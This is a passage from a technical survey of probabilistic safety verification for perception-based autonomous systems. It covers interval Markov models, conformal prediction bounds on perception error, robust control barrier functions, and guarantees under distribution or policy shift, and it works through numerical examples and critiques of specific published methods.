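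If every interval contains the true rates for its bin, the real system is one of the systems that the interval model describes, so its safety probability is at least the lowest among them.

The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate. Cleaveland and colleagues leave studying this assumption to future work. The assumption is strong because a logistic curve in one variable can only rise or only fall. Suppose the true rate is 90% throughout a 5-metre bin, except for a half-metre stretch where a reflection lowers it to 20%. The average is 83%, and the fitted curve might vary by only 2 points. With any reasonable number of frames, the interval would then exclude 20%. A car that crosses this stretch in one time step may come to no harm, but one that moves through it slowly could fail to brake for several steps.

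Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on the braking car, first with a synthetic detector and then with YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator. Some of the simpler models missed the true probability of a safe run. In CARLA, the measured probability was about 0.34 (0.30 to 0.38 with 95% confidence), so a model that guarantees clearly more than 0.38 is too optimistic. A mid-range value like this makes a good test because errors in either direction are visible. If a system were safe in 999 of 1,000 runs, an optimistic model would be hard to detect with 500 runs.

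Leaving out the intervals can make a car look too safe. Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses the obstacle in any of ten critical steps, and the true miss rate is 0.5%. The probability of a crash is then $1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%$. If the 300 test frames contain no misses, a chain built from point estimates gives 0%. An interval model with an upper bound of 2% gives a worst case of $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$. This is almost four times the true risk, but overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it. Leaving out only the enlargement is just as risky when the detector is worst in the part of the bin where the critical steps occur.

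Scarbro and Mangal compared point-estimate and interval models in simulated closed-loop runs of the TaxiNet aircraft. They used each model in a shield, a program that blocks an action if the aircraft is too likely to be in a state where that action is unsafe. Each shield ran at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. The aircraft left its permitted range of positions and headings in 35.5% of 200 runs with the point-estimate shield, compared with 25.5% with the interval shield. But the interval shield blocked every available action in 21.5% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the point-estimate shield, so the share of runs that ended safely rose only from 49% to 53%. When Scarbro and Mangal searched for the most harmful error rates within the intervals, the interval shield again had fewer failures (27% against 37.5%), but it blocked every action in so many runs that fewer ended safely (38.5%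 against 48.5%).

### An interval model of a whole vision-based loop

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues build an interval model whose states each pair a true state with an estimate. They assume that the controller and the dynamics are known.

1. Divide the true states and the estimates into small tiles.
2. Place the system in each state tile many times, record the estimates, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate tile.
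3. For each pair of tiles, apply the controller and the dynamics at the corners, and draw a box around the results. Every tile that the box touches is a possible next state.
4. Let the PRISM model checker choose both the next tile and the probabilities of the estimates so that the specification is least likely to hold.

In their first test, a simulated agent starts at (0, 0) and has to come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's. With 200 estimates for each of 576 tiles, the model guarantees success with probability 0.69 from the start and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). In the unshifted environment that Peper and colleagues used for comparison, every recorded run succeeded, so the model is very conservative. One reason is that a box usually touches more tiles than the agent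 can really reach. Smaller tiles help a lot. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 1 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998. (The main experiment also used tiles 0.5 units wide, so its lower figures must come from other differences in the set-up.)

In the second test, a real vision network estimates the position of an underpowered car from a noisy image. The car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The model guarantees that it reaches the top with probability 0.9991 from position 0.2 at a speed of 0.07, and from position 0.3 at a speed of 0.06. These results provide little evidence about perception because, according to the benchmark's standard equations, a car in either state is moving fast enough to reach the goal at 0.45 within four steps, even if the controller pushes it backwards every time. Peper and colleagues say that systems with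 nonlinear dynamics, such as this car, are hard to verify because the model easily becomes either too conservative or too large.

Their published algorithm also has several gaps. It divides the error budget among the possible estimates but not among the state tiles, so the 95% confidence applies to each tile separately and not to all 576 together. For the hill-climbing car, dividing the budget among the tiles as well would make the intervals about 60% wider. The algorithm computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data, but an estimate with a probability of 1% is absent from 200 samples 13% of the time. Scarbro and Mangal's rule for zero counts would give such an estimate an upper bound. Cleaveland and colleagues widen the intervals to account for variation within a tile, but this algorithm does not. It also checks only the corners of each tile, so it can miss a next state if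 the controller, here a neural network that chooses among three commands, acts differently in the middle.

### A probability about a probability

Peper and colleagues state their guarantee as two nested probabilities:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\, \Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{the run satisfies } \varphi) \ge 1-\beta \,\Big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The inner probability is about runs, so $1-\beta = 0.69$ means that at least 69% of runs from this starting point succeed. The outer probability is about the dataset from which the engineers built the model. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) describes the remaining $\alpha$ in a similar guarantee as the chance of using a dataset that leads to an invalid solution. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and valid intervals, at least 95% of datasets would yield a value of $1-\beta$ no higher than the true success rate.

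For at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of datasets, all the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the real system is then at least as safe as the worst case in the model. The proof assumes nothing about safety for the other datasets. The guarantee applies to the environment that produced the data, and Peper and colleagues use a separate statistical test for new environments.

The two kinds of failure have different consequences for an operator with many vehicles. If 1% of runs fail, the failures are scattered across the fleet, and the operator can count them. If the dataset was misleading, the computed figure is wrong for every vehicle that uses the same network, and the true failure rate may be much higher than 1%. It therefore makes sense to choose a very small $\alpha$. For 300 frames without a miss in a single bin, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the upper bound on the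 miss rate only from 1% to 2.3%.

The inner probability can fall as runs get longer, even when confidence in the data is high. Scarbro and Mangal prove a nested guarantee for their shield in which each step preserves safety with probability at least $\beta\gamma$. The shield's threshold is $\beta$ (not the failure probability of Peper and colleagues), and $\gamma$ is the probability that an action the shield is meant to allow keeps the system in its safe set. Over $H$ steps, the guaranteed probability is $(\beta\gamma)^H$. Even with $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, this is only 0.36 after 20 steps.

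## Conformal bounds on perception error

An interval model bounds how often a detector makes each kind of error. If perception instead returns a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, a proof needs a limit on how large the error can be. Conformal prediction derives this limit from a list of past errors. It assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but its guarantee holds only on average, so its usefulness depends on what the average covers.

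### The rank of a new error

Suppose engineers run a perception component on $N$ labelled images that it did not see in training, and record the $N$ errors. The next image will add one more. The $N+1$ errors are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not change when we reorder them, for instance because all the images are independent draws from the same source. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $N+1$. With probability $k/(N+1)$ it is among the $k$ smallest, and in that case it is no larger than $e_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest calibration error. So

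$$\Pr\big[\,e_{\text{new}} \le e_{(k)}\,\big] \;\ge\; \frac{k}{N+1}.$$

For a failure probability of $\alpha$, we choose $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest error for 99 images and the largest error for 19 images. With 18 images, $k$ would be 19, so there is no finite bound at this level.

The method is called split conformal prediction because engineers split their labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. If they calibrated on training images, the recorded errors would tend to be smaller than errors on new images, and a new error would no longer be equally likely to take each rank among them.

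### Two random draws behind one percentage

Yang, Pappas and colleagues point out in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023) that the probability is marginal, meaning that it is taken over both the new error and the draw of the calibration data. If many teams each collected their own 19 calibration images, computed a bound and tested it on one new image, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the tests on average.

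In practice, a team calibrates once and uses the same bound for years. That bound may cover more or less than 95% of future errors. If errors are independent and have no ties, the share covered follows a known distribution. With 19 calibration images, about 14% of teams ($0.9^{19}$) get a bound that covers less than 90% of new errors. With 999 images, the bound almost always covers between 93% and 97%.

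A team that wants 95% confidence that its own calibration set yields at least 95% coverage can use the largest of 59 calibration errors as its bound, since $0.95^{59} < 0.05$. Interval models give the same kind of nested guarantee. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, also state the two probabilities separately, with one limit on the error rate and another on the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative.

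### From one time step to a whole run

For a proof about a closed loop, the bound must hold throughout a run. Errors within a run are usually not exchangeable, because the error at one step resembles the error at the step before and may grow as the car nears a corner. But separate runs are exchangeable if they use the same controller and their starting states and conditions come from the same distribution. So $N$ must now be the number of runs instead of the number of images.

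Suppose we want 95% coverage over 100 steps. We can compute a separate bound for each step from the $N$ errors recorded at that step, and combine the bounds using the union bound. Each bound may then fail with probability at most $0.05/100 = 0.0005$. A finite bound requires $(N+1) \cdot 0.0005 \ge 1$, so we need at least 1,999 calibration runs.

The alternative is to give each run a single score, the largest error in it. If the score of a new run is below the bound, so is every error in that run. The rank argument applies to the scores directly, and 19 runs are enough. The errors within a run can be correlated in any way, because the score already includes the effect. For the same reason, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for robots on complete trajectories.

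With a single score, if errors are about 10 centimetres on straight road and 50 in curves, the curves determine the bound everywhere. We can correct this by dividing each error by its typical size at that time step before taking the maximum. If the bound on the rescaled score is 2, the car gets a bound of 20 centimetres on the straight and 1 metre in the curve. We must estimate the typical sizes from runs that aren't used for calibration. In 2024, Cleaveland and co-authors published a method that chooses these scaling factors by optimisation, which is the baseline in the experiments on state-dependent bounds below.

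### The bound as noise in a reachability computation

Once we have a bound on the perception error that holds over whole runs, the rest of the proof can be deterministic. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, treat the error as noise within this bound and compute reachable sets that allow for all such noise. They prove that a run stays in these sets with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because it can only leave them if some earlier error exceeded the bound, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

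The car that steers back by half of its estimated offset follows $x' = x - 0.5z$. If $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then $|x'| \le 0.5\,|x| + 0.5\,\varepsilon$. Suppose the car starts within 1 metre of the centre line and the conformal bound is 0.4 metres. Its offset is then at most 0.7 metres after one step, 0.55 after two and 0.475 after three, and these limits approach 0.4. All the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

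If the calibration runs lasted 100 steps, the score does not bound the error at step 101, so the sequence does not prove safety beyond step 100, even though the offset never exceeds 1 metre. To cover longer runs, engineers have to record longer calibration runs.

### The bound as a margin in a barrier function

The reachability computation checks a controller that already exists. A control barrier function uses the error bound to restrict the controller's actions while the system is running. Let the state change at the rate $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, and let the safe set consist of the states with $h(x) \ge 0$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if for every safe state there is an action $u$ with

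$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \;>\; -\kappa(h(x)),$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0) = 0$. The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and the limit on its fall shrinks to zero at the boundary. To obey this condition, the controller has to know $x$.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replaced $x$ by the estimate $\hat x$ and made the condition stricter:

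$$\nabla h(\hat x) \cdot \big(f(\hat x) + g(\hat x)u\big) - \big(a + b\,\lVert u \rVert\big) \;>\; -\kappa(h(\hat x)).$$

If the estimate is at most $\varepsilon$ away from the true state, $a$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of $\nabla h \cdot f$ and $\kappa(h)$, and $b$ is $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla h \cdot g$. These terms bound how much the condition can differ between $\hat x$ and $x$, so an action that passes the stricter test at $\hat x$ also passes the original one at $x$. The term with $b$ grows with the size of the action because a larger action can do more harm when the controller misjudges its effect.

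For a car that sets its own speed $u$, the distance $d$ to an obstacle changes at the rate $-u$. With $h = d - 5$ and $\kappa(h) = h$ (per second), the ordinary condition limits the speed to $d - 5$. Here $a = \varepsilon$ and $b = 0$, so the robust version limits it to $\hat d - 5 - \varepsilon$. At an estimated 15 metres with an error of up to 2 metres, the car may drive at up to 8 metres per second instead of 10. If a later estimate drops below 7 metres, the condition requires the car to reverse, although standing still would be safe. Implementations often soften the condition so that some action is always available, but Dean and colleagues note that the softened controller does not necessarily enforce safety.

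They tested the idea on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, the Segway left the safe set under a controller with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside under the robust one. The result was the same when a learned model estimated the pitch from camera images. In the robust controller's run with that model, the largest estimation error was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the controller allowed for. Even this small excess matters because the theorem is about worst-case errors, and it gives no method for finding a trustworthy $\varepsilon$.

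*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020), by Dean and co-authors, designed robust controllers for linear systems with a learned perception map. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2021) proved a uniform error bound for kernel regression, which averages over nearby training examples, provided that the examples are dense enough. Neither the bound nor its proof applies to arbitrary neural networks.

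Yang and colleagues take $\varepsilon$ from conformal prediction, which works for any network and any noise distribution. They place the system in each state of a grid, record many noisy sensor readings there, and compute a conformal bound for that state. The margin is the largest of these bounds plus an allowance for states between the grid points, which assumes that sensor readings change gradually with the state. This is a strong assumption for a camera, since moving a few centimetres can bring a pedestrian into view from behind a van. The controller takes a reading, chooses an action that satisfies the robust condition, and holds that action until the system could have moved too far for the reading to be useful.

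Each reading stays within the margin with probability $1-\alpha$, so the guaranteed probability that all $m$ readings do is $(1-\alpha)^m$, provided the noise is independent from one reading to the next. In the experiment, a simulated model car used a laser scanner to drive along a corridor 1.5 metres wide and around a corner. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the error bound was 0.34 metres. Of 100 runs of 30 seconds, 93% were safe with the robust barrier function and 16% with an ordinary one.

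The 93% was measured, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing for these runs. The controller's total margin was 0.35 metres, which left only 1 centimetre for movement between readings. At the car's top speed of about 1.4 metres per second, that requires a new reading every 7 milliseconds, or over 4,000 per run. The guarantee weakens with each reading and falls below 6% after ten ($0.75^{10}$). A 95% guarantee for 30 seconds would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.000012, which requires more than 80,000 calibration readings for every state in the grid, but the whole calibration set contained 12,500. The robust controller did well anyway, presumably because a single reading outside the margin rarely causes a collision when the next one comes milliseconds later.

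Other controllers can use the same kind of margin. *Safe ACC Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses a conformal bound in an adaptive cruise controller that repeatedly plans ahead and leaves a margin around each plan for estimation errors.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

Mitra and colleagues report that a single bound for all states works in fairly stationary environments but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary. Perception contracts were meant to remove this weakness. Scaling the errors by time step helps only if all runs reach the difficult places at about the same time. Geng and colleagues instead divide the state space into regions and compute a bound for each.

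A run's score in a region is its largest perception error there, and runs that never visit the region are excluded. Each region $i$ gets a failure probability $\alpha_i$, and the $\alpha_i$ add up to $\alpha$. By the union bound, all the regional bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Because the sum is over regions instead of time steps, $\alpha$ is divided into far fewer parts. If $\alpha = 0.05$ is split equally among seven regions, 139 runs through each region are enough for finite bounds, however long the runs are.

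To choose the regions, Geng and colleagues cut the state space parallel to its axes and score each division by the size of the resulting bounds. Bounds in frequently visited regions count more, and so do bounds that apply early in a run, because early uncertainty has more time to grow. Moving a cut changes the score in jumps, so they use a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with 1,000 random sets of cuts, each with equal values of $\alpha_i$.
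2. Keep the better half.
3. Refill the population by combining the cuts and the $\alpha_i$ of two randomly chosen survivors, and change some of them at random.
4. Repeat this for 100 generations and take the best result.

The algorithm can thus give a larger share of the failure probability to regions with large errors, where slightly lower confidence shrinks the bound a lot. It must not use the runs that later determine the bounds, because it would then tend to choose cuts that happen to give small bounds on those particular runs.

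Regions make the reachability computation slower. If a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the verifier must split it and follow each branch with its own error bound. A controller that switches between actions also forces splits, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. When the number exceeds a chosen limit, the verifier groups branches whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one set that contains all of its members. This keeps the proof sound, but the new set also contains states that no branch could reach.

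The first test was Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Peper and colleagues also used. A network estimates the car's position from an image. Geng and colleagues gave the network blurred images, which it had not seen in training, and this made its errors depend strongly on the car's position. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The table compares the best of four time-based versions with regional bounds that have unequal $\alpha_i$, at a target coverage of 95%.

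| Bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Largest width at any step | Hours to verify | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |
| 2 regions | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96.4 | 95.2% |
| 3 regions | 6.016 | 0.202 | 99.5 | 96.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.254 | 0.166 | 110.6 | 95.2% |
| 7 regions | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 | 94.8% |

With seven regions, the reachable sets are about 21% smaller in total, but verification takes almost six times as long. Using only two regions gives much worse results than the time-based method, probably because a single cut cannot separate the positions with large errors from the rest. Unequal shares make little difference with seven regions, where equal shares give a total width of 4.360 in 256 hours.

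The second test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner guided by a laser scanner. Its perception component combines a network with a particle filter, so each estimate also depends on earlier readings. The method still works because the score comes from complete runs. Most of the error occurs near the corner. The controller steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the estimated error, and this switching causes most of the branches.

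With nine regions, the reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based version. That difference of half a percent is too small to support the claim in the paper's introduction that the sets are significantly smaller in both case studies. The guaranteed distance from the walls was 20.95 centimetres, about 1 centimetre more than the 19.99 achieved by the time-based version that did best on this measure. The regional bounds covered 97.5% of the test runs and the time-based bounds about 95%, so the regional sets would have been smaller still if both had covered exactly 95%.

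Merging branches made a bigger difference to this car:

| Most branches allowed | Hours | Guaranteed distance from walls (cm) | Total area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 | 8.99 | 3.885 |
| 50 | 74 | 19.92 | 3.063 |
| 100 | 109 | 20.95 | 2.614 |
| 300 | 213 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
| 500 | 336 | 20.95 | 2.446 |

The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied. Allowing more than 100 branches therefore tightens the later sets but doesn't change the smallest distance from the walls. An engineer who only wants to know whether the car hits a wall can use a limit of 100, which takes a third of the time that 500 takes.

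### Objects that the detector misses

An object detector can draw a box in the wrong place or miss an object entirely. A conformal margin accounts for misplaced boxes by enlarging them. If a predicted box runs from pixel 100 to pixel 150 and the pedestrian from 96 to 155, the box needs a margin of 5 pixels on each side to cover the pedestrian. Engineers can rank these margins over a calibration set like any other error. But if they record margins only for detected objects, the resulting 95% coverage guarantee does not apply to pedestrians the detector misses.

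Bounding the misses requires calibrating the confidence threshold, the score below which the detector discards a box. A lower threshold leads to fewer misses and more false alarms. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the fraction of objects missed in image $i$, where a larger $\lambda$ means a lower threshold. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction from yes-or-no failures to such fractions, chooses the smallest $\lambda$ with

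$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\Big) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The added 1 accounts for the next image, on which the detector might miss everything. With 199 calibration images and a budget of 10%, the losses can total at most 19, so the average miss fraction in the calibration set must be slightly below 10%. If the images are exchangeable and some threshold meets the budget, the expected miss fraction for a new image is then at most 10%. This bound is an average over images, so it allows the detector to miss one pedestrian in ten in every image, or all the pedestrians in every tenth image.

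In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first calibrate the confidence threshold that determines which boxes are kept. They then calibrate a margin for the boxes and a set of possible classes for each object. The order matters because the errors of the boxes depend on which boxes are kept. Their main losses for the threshold only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects, so three boxes on an empty wall can offset three missed pedestrians. The next step matches every true object to its nearest box and enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the objects. A missed pedestrian therefore counts as an error in this step, but the method may cover the pedestrian by greatly enlarging the box around a nearby lamp post, and it can't cover anything in an image without boxes.

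*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) uses a stricter criterion in its detection experiment. An object is safe only if at least one remaining box of the correct class covers a required share of the object, such as half. A planner can use this criterion more easily because it rules out both the box on the wall and the wrong class.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reran four configurations of the method of Andéol and colleagues on everyday photographs. The overall error was between 8.3% and 10%, within the 10% budget. But in three of the four configurations, the sets of possible classes contained about 38 to 67 of the 80 classes on average, and sets that large are of little use to a car even when they include the correct class. The box margins were much smaller than in the original paper, which Taylor and colleagues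 attribute to a probable fault in how the published code rescales boxes.

They then calibrated the threshold for driving scenes with a miss budget of 20%. On a set of photographs taken in fog, rain, sand and snow, a separate threshold for each condition kept misses at about 19%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night images from a larger driving collection, the same budget produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one and still drive. Much stricter budgets were impossible because, even at the lowest threshold, the detector produced no usable box for 11% to 18% of objects.

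A per-image bound on misses is also not enough for a closed-loop proof, since the misses may be consecutive. A conformal bound on the trajectory score avoids this problem. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away, brakes fully whenever it detects the obstacle, and needs 25 metres to stop. Let the score of a run be the total time without a detection. If the conformal bound on this score is 0.6 seconds, the car travels at most 12 metres without braking. It then stops at least 13 metres from the obstacle in 95% of runs, even if all the misses are consecutive. The calibration runs have to use the same controller, because the controller influences what the camera sees. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) address this dependence in *Perceive With Confidence*. They calibrate a pretrained detector for robot navigation so that the guarantee still holds when the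 states the robot visits change.

### "95% safe" in fog

Suppose 4% of a car's runs take place in fog. Engineers calibrate on 999 runs, 40 of them foggy, and use the 950th smallest error as the bound, which leaves 49 errors above it. If the foggy runs have the 40 largest errors, all of them are above the bound, along with 9 of the 959 clear runs. The bound then covers 99% of clear runs and hardly any foggy ones, but average coverage is still 95%. The 95% guarantee applies to a run picked at random from the whole year and gives no assurance for a run known to be in fog.

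This can happen even under common conditions. More than a quarter of the bad-weather photographs that Taylor and colleagues used show fog. A single threshold for all the photographs, set for a miss budget of 20%, missed 25% of objects in the foggy ones and exceeded the budget there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

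Regional bounds solve part of the problem. Only runs that visit a region determine its bound, so the many runs that never reach a dangerous region cannot mask errors in the few that do. But fog is not confined to one region, and foggy runs are still a small minority within each, so their errors can still be masked.

Calibrating separately for fog gives a guarantee for foggy runs. The 40 foggy runs above are enough for a 95% bound, which is the second-largest of their scores. This bound may be too large for the safety proof to succeed, but then the operator at least knows not to drive in fog. The car also has to recognise fog to choose the right bound. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog.

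Engineers also cannot keep dividing the data until every situation has its own bound. Fog at night on a wet road may occur in two of the 999 runs, and two scores are too few to give a finite 95% bound. Andéol and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data. Someone therefore has to choose which conditions get their own bounds, and the guarantee averages over everything else.

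A much higher coverage leaves less room for such averaging. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses 99.99% coverage to calibrate the regions where a robot expects a person's joints to be. On test data, the person was outside the predicted region 1.6 times in 10,000, slightly more often than intended but about 300 times less often than a 95% bound would allow. If the bound failed every time in a condition that occurs in 4% of cases, it would violate the 99.99% guarantee. At this level, however, the rank argument requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. If the bound has to hold separately in fog and 4% of runs are foggy, engineers would have to record about 250,000 runs or deliberately collect data in fog.

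## Guarantees when the environment or the policy changes

A conformal bound that averages over fog and clear weather at least describes the mix of runs it came from. When the mix changes, even the average may be wrong. Suppose perception errs with probability $e(s)$ in state $s$, and the system spends a share $\mu(s)$ of its time there. The overall error rate is

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\, e(s).$$

Distribution shift can change either factor. If an aircraft flies to a new airport, or if it starts to snow, $e(s)$ changes because the same position now produces different images. If engineers change the controller, $\mu(s)$ changes because the system visits different states, though the network is as accurate as before in each state.

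Interval models estimate $e(s)$ separately for each small region of the state space, so engineers can reuse the intervals with a new controller if errors vary little within each region. A conformal bound on the largest error in a run also depends on $\mu(s)$, so a new controller needs a new bound. A change in $e(s)$ can invalidate both the intervals and the conformal bound.

### Checking an old model against new data

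Peper and colleagues test whether an interval model built in one environment still describes another. The test needs recordings from the new environment with known true states. It treats each tile of the state space separately:

1. Start with a belief that considers every distribution over the possible estimates equally plausible. Mathematically, this is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all 1.
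2. Count how often each estimate occurs in the new data, and add the counts to the parameters. Counts of 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 give parameters of 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8.
3. Draw many distributions from the updated belief. The share that lies inside the old intervals is the tile's conformance confidence.

For a detector with a one-bit output, we can calculate this share directly. Suppose the old interval allows a miss rate of up to 2%. After 100 new frames, the share is 87% if there were no misses, 60% if there was one, and below 2% if there were five. With no new frames it is 2%, so a low value can mean that the environment has changed or that the tile has too little data.

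The old data determine the interval but not the belief, so a good record in the old environment doesn't count as evidence about the new one. This caution is appropriate, but it means the test needs a lot of labelled data. Engineers who have that much data could often build a new interval model instead. Building one took about two minutes in the waypoint task.

The safety guarantee holds only if the intervals hold in every tile at once. Peper and colleagues summarise the tiles by their median confidence, because tiles with few observations often make the minimum very low. But the median can be 0.9 even when the intervals fail completely in almost half of the tiles, for instance if snow hides one end of a runway.

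They present their theorem as a guarantee for the most conservative version, which uses the minimum. The proof in the appendix assumes that the whole new system lies inside the interval model with probability $1-\gamma$, and it never derives this from the values for single tiles. The minimum can't supply it, because it bounds the joint probability from the wrong side:

$$\Pr(\text{all tiles conform}) \;\le\; \min_s \Pr(\text{tile } s \text{ conforms}).$$

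Since the beliefs about different tiles are independent, the joint probability is the product of the tiles' probabilities. If each of 576 tiles has a confidence of 0.99, the minimum is 0.99 but the joint probability is 0.003. A joint probability of 95% would require about 99.991% in every tile. In four tests without shift, the median confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78, and just 20 tiles at 0.78 would bring the joint probability below 1%. Joint conformance is more than safety requires, though, because many tiles may hardly affect a run. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most probable states, but they have not yet done so.

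The median did work as an alarm. It was zero in all ten shifted environments, where the success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. But these were easy cases that an engineer would have noticed from the success rate alone. The smallest shift was 2.45 units, more than the 2-unit radius of the goal, and smaller shifts were left out because they couldn't be labeled conclusively.

### A margin for a shift of limited size

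Robust conformal prediction replaces data from the new environment with a limit on how much has changed. In the notation of Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, the enlarged bound is

$$C^{\text{rob}} = C + \Delta(r;\, R_1, \ldots, R_K),$$

where $C$ is the ordinary conformal bound, $R_1, \ldots, R_K$ are the calibration errors, and $r$ limits the distance between the old and new error distributions. The correction $\Delta$ depends on how we measure distance.

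The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, one of the options, allows two kinds of change. Every error may grow by up to $a$, and a share $\rho$ of the runs may change arbitrarily. With $N$ calibration runs, a failure probability of $\alpha$ and $e_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest error, this gives

$$C^{\text{rob}} = e_{(k)} + a, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha+\rho) \rceil.$$

Suppose the share of foggy runs rises from 4% to at most 7%, and a worn lens adds up to 10 centimetres to every error. Then $\rho = 0.03$. With 999 calibration runs, the bound for a 95% guarantee is the 980th smallest error plus 10 centimetres, whereas without these changes it would be the 950th smallest error. If the share of foggy runs could rise by 5 percentage points, $k$ would be 1,000, which is more than the number of calibration runs, so there would be no finite bound.

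The guarantee requires a value for $r$, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge cannot be supplied without prior knowledge. Their planner is designed to keep $r$ small. It steers a vehicle around other moving agents, so the errors are in predictions of where those agents will go, but the same calculation works for perception errors. They assume that the shift depends on something observable, such as traffic density or visibility, and train a generative model to produce the prediction errors typical of each value of this quantity. During operation, the planner measures the quantity, generates matching errors and computes a conformal bound from them. The correction then only has to cover the difference between generated and real errors. Estimating this difference still requires some real data from the new conditions, or from the most similar known ones.

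In a simulated corridor with two other agents, Rahaman and colleagues varied where the agents were heading. They trained the generative model on five of ten environments and tested the planner on all ten. With the correction, the planner was almost always safe and met its 90% coverage target in every environment. Without it, collisions occurred when the vehicle followed its initial plan to the end. Continual replanning prevented many collisions even where coverage had dropped. Each planning step took up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated samples. This may be too slow, because the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second.

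The observed quantity also has to reflect what has changed. This experiment used the average sideways speed of the other agents, which would not reveal a dirty lens.

### How a safety margin can invalidate itself

Unlike a change in the weather, a policy change is something engineers cause themselves, often while trying to make the system safer. Suppose a car follows another at a distance of 20 metres plus a margin $r$, and the 95% bound on its perception error is a tenth of the distance. Engineers calibrate with $r = 0$ and obtain a bound of 2 metres. When they add this as a margin, the car follows at 22 metres, where the bound is 2.2 metres, so the margin is too small. The shortfall would be much larger at night if the headlights reached only 21 metres.

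*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which a correctly calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The error is in the model of the system's motion rather than in perception, but the margin enters a control barrier function in much the same way as a margin for perception error. The position $x$ must not fall below 0. The model is $\dot x = u$, but the true dynamics are $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, so a positive command moves the system backwards.

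The calibration policy always uses $u = -0.3$. In reality this increases $x$, so every run is safe. For runs of 2 seconds that start between 0 and 1, the 90% bound on the model error is 1.34. With this margin, the barrier function requires $u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x$. At $x = 0.5$, the command is at least 1.09, and the system moves towards the boundary at 1.63 units per second. Every run becomes unsafe. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme assumption, but in this example no amount of calibration data from the old policy would help.

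### Calibrating for every viewpoint

Dixit and colleagues avoid the circularity by making the calibration independent of the policy. Their detector draws boxes around obstacles in a room. For each calibration room, they compute the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover all obstacles from every viewpoint, and then rank these values across rooms. In a new room from the same distribution, the enlarged boxes cover everything from every viewpoint with probability $1-\epsilon$. A planner may then choose any route. The method thus puts no limit on how far a policy update moves the robot's states, as long as the update doesn't move the obstacles. (In practice, "every viewpoint" means a fixed set of sampled positions that the planner uses.)

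The worst viewpoint in each room determines the enlargement, so the boxes start out large. The robot shrinks them by treating space as occupied only if it lies inside the boxes from every view so far. If the boxes from every view cover an obstacle, their intersection covers it too, so this step does not increase the failure probability.

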